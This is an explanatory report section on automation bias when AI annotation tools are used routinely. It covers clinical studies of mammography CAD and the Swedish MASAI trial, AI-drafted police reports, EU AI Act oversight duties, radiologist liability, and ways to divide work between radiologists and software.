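Unaided labels can be wrong, and they can change for reasons unrelated to suggestions. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes two studies of hate speech labeling. People's labels depended on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, and people became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. A comparison of assisted and unaided labels should therefore show both groups the same screens, with the items in the same order.

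## What has happened where machine annotations are in routine use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours, and the researchers knew which annotations were wrong. In a screening programme, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, and most show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They may use the same software for years, and a mistake can harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. These conditions are hard to recreate in a laboratory, but clinical records capture their effects.

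The drawback is that nobody in a clinic knows the right answers at the time. As Kunar points out, radiologists are by definition unaware of the cancers they miss, and a miss comes to light only if a later scan shows it or the woman develops symptoms. Researchers usually wait a year or two and count the cancers that doctors diagnose in that time:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed later in the follow-up period)

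If a missed cancer stays hidden beyond the follow-up period, the radiologist's all-clear is recorded as correct. Sensitivity can also rise even when just as many women are diagnosed late. Suppose radiologists find eight cancers and two more appear during follow-up, so sensitivity is 80%. If software helps them find two additional slow-growing cancers that would have stayed hidden, sensitivity rises to 83% (10 out of 12), but the same two women are still diagnosed late.

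### Mammography software in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, for use after the radiologist had looked at the image without it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues describe its spread in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Much of the early support for CAD came from laboratory tests of how many cancers the software marked on selected images.

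In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists called back 32% more women for tests and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in early detection. The researchers estimated that for each additional cancer found, 156 women without cancer were called back and 14 of them had a biopsy.

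Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The table shows the results of both studies.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's 2007 study: seven facilities before and after | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues: all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
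| Lehman and colleagues: radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The figures in the first row give a d′ of about 2.1 both before and after the seven facilities introduced CAD, and a criterion c that fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Radiologists there had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancers from healthy images. The rise in sensitivity could also be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD.

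The large number of false marks may explain the extra recalls. NIH reports that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked. In Kunar's laboratory experiments, about one box in five surrounded a cancer. The students in those experiments therefore had far better reason to trust the boxes than radiologists did, so it is risky to use the results to predict the effect of CAD in clinics.

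*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) covered 1.6 million film mammograms from seven states. According to Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, specificity was again lower with CAD, and sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it.

In the study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. With CAD, they found slightly more cancers confined to the milk ducts (1.2 compared with 0.9 per 1,000), some of which may never become dangerous, but they did not find invasive cancers any more often. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so there was no sign that radiologists needed time to get used to it.

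The last row of the table is the most worrying because it compares the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with it. This fits the laboratory finding that people miss more unmarked cancers when they expect marks. Lehman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. However, the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in the other unaided examinations, they included roughly 230 cancers, and a 6.3-point difference is about 14 cancers. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

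The most optimistic estimate is that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. It comes partly from studies in which radiologists recorded an answer, looked at the marks and then answered again. As discussed earlier, this design can give CAD credit for cancers that the radiologist would have found alone.

A British randomised trial of 31,057 women provides stronger evidence in CAD's favour. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it. Yee reports in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* that the two approaches performed comparably. Two readers usually find more small cancers than one, so CAD probably helped the single reader. British programmes already used two readers, so CAD could replace one of them, whereas American clinics mostly added CAD to a single reader in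 the hope of improving results.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The MASAI trial tested newer software on a larger scale, randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Older CAD looked for features such as shape and texture that programmers had defined by hand, while newer systems learn the features from large collections of images (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*).

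In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score for every examination, along with marks on suspicious places if the score was at least 8. They read each examination first without the marks and then with them, so the marks could not have influenced the first reading, although the score might have.

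*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, which concerns *interval cancers*. Screening did not find these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

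| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the most they would tolerate. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI support did not greatly increase interval cancers, but the observed reduction could be due to chance.

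The gain in sensitivity was statistically clearer but is weaker evidence of benefit. By the formula given earlier, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if radiologists had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the interval rate had stayed at 1.76. Most of the gain would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. AI-supported reading found about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer it may have avoided. Standard screening might have found some of the rest at the next round, in which case the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis, but others might never have caused harm.

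The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. The position paper reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it interprets as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the ducts, the opposite of the pattern with older CAD. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues did not formally test these differences.

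Extra recalls were also rarer than with older CAD. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it. False positives were equally common in both groups.

These results are consistent with the British experiment in which readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the software had missed. Suppose software marks 90 cancers out of 100. With the same drop on the other ten, readers would miss about three more cancers, but a gain of four points on the marked ones would make up for it. MASAI measured the net effect of such gains and losses. Because it also changed how many people read each examination, its results can't show how much the marks themselves helped or whether a different display would have worked better.

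In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results, and the software acted as an independent third reader. If the software gave a high enough score, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement worked better than conventional reading by two people. It protects the individual readings from anchoring, but not the group discussion.

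### Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Police departments in the United States have begun using software that drafts officers' incident reports. Axon, a large maker of body cameras, introduced one such product, Draft One, in 2024. It transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with blanks for details the officer must add. The officer then edits the text and confirms that it is accurate.

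The drafts come only from the sound, so they are likely to leave out anything that nobody mentioned aloud. If a man silently hides something behind his back, the officer has to remember to add it. The draft may also contain words the software misheard, and Fraser's experiments with unclear recordings suggest that an officer who replays the sound with the wrong words in mind may not correct them. The draft could also alter the officer's memory of the incident, much as the word "smashed" led some students to remember broken glass.

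*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised experiment with a police department in New Hampshire, found that AI assistance did not make officers write reports faster. It measured writing time but did not test whether the AI drafts changed what officers reported. An experiment to test that could stage an incident, give some officers a draft with a planted error, and have others write without a draft. Some of the officers given a draft could record what they remember before reading it, to test whether this makes them less likely to repeat the error.

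Some states have made rules without waiting for such evidence. In Utah, a report that an officer wrote with AI must carry a notice, and the officer must certify that they have checked it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a similar notice and a signature. It also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and to record which footage the software used. With the draft, a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed, but not what the officer would have written alone, because neither state requires officers to record their own account before reading the draft.

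### Laws and lawsuits

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often people follow wrong output, or to show the source before the annotation. A supplier might try to meet its awareness requirement with training or an on-screen notice, but the experiments on warnings suggest that these do little by themselves. For software that identifies people from a distance, such as live face recognition, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border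 control. If both people see the software's score, they may still accept the same mistake, as may have happened with the Swedish radiologists who discussed cases after seeing the same AI score.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for many high-risk systems. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

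Professional guidance covers more of what happens after a hospital buys the software. Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies, warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the output properly. They advise hospitals to test software on their own patients before using it and to monitor its accuracy afterwards. A hospital that monitors only the software could overlook radiologists checking less carefully while the software's accuracy stays the same.

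The threat of a lawsuit could influence radiologists more directly. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein discusses his research on how jurors judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the image only once, after seeing the AI's output, than if she had read it both before and after. Bernstein says hospitals face a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but reduces legal risk.

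Jurors may see a first reading without AI as a sign of care, but trials of source-first reading had mixed results on whether it improves the final decision. A saved first answer could also count against a radiologist. If she correctly recorded "abnormal" but changed it after the software labeled the image normal, the patient's lawyer could show that she had seen the problem and then deferred to the software. The experiments Bernstein describes don't seem to have covered that situation.

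He also reports that people hold radiologists more liable for missing an abnormality when an AI had found it than when there was no AI. This gives radiologists a reason to accept the software's warnings even when they disagree, as his earlier experiment suggested. People were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI if they knew how often it made mistakes. Publishing error rates might therefore make radiologists more willing to overrule software, even though stating a system's accuracy had little direct effect on people matching faces.

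### Giving people and software separate jobs

If people combine their own judgement with a machine's badly, one solution is to stop asking them to combine the two. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose this in a commentary that Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes. They suggest three ways to divide the work, which hospitals could mix:

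- The software first gathers background from the patient's records, and a radiologist then interprets the image.
- A radiologist interprets the image first, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

In the first arrangement, the radiologist doesn't see the software's opinion of the image, but she does see the patient background it has chosen. If the summary mentions a previous cancer and leaves out a recent injury, she may mistake a bruise for a tumour. The second arrangement protects her reading better because she finishes it before the software writes anything, though she still has to check that the draft matches what she saw.

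Only the third removes the radiologist from some decisions. This fits the theoretical result by Amin and colleagues that either the person or the machine should decide alone when their information overlaps heavily. MASAI used AI to decide how many people read each examination, but at least one radiologist still read every one, so it can't show what would happen if nobody did. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI.

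A hospital that lets software clear some images alone must choose a score below which no radiologist looks at the image. Bernstein told AJMC that a more cautious threshold would let fewer abnormal images through but leave radiologists with more to read. Hospitals would also find it hard to check whether they had chosen the right threshold. In the earlier hypothetical example, about one unmarked image in 2,200 contained a cancer. If the software cleared 100,000 such images, it would miss about 45 cancers, but a radiologist who rechecked 1,000 of those images at random would probably find none. The hospital would have to recheck many more, or wait a year or two for the missed cancers to be diagnosed.
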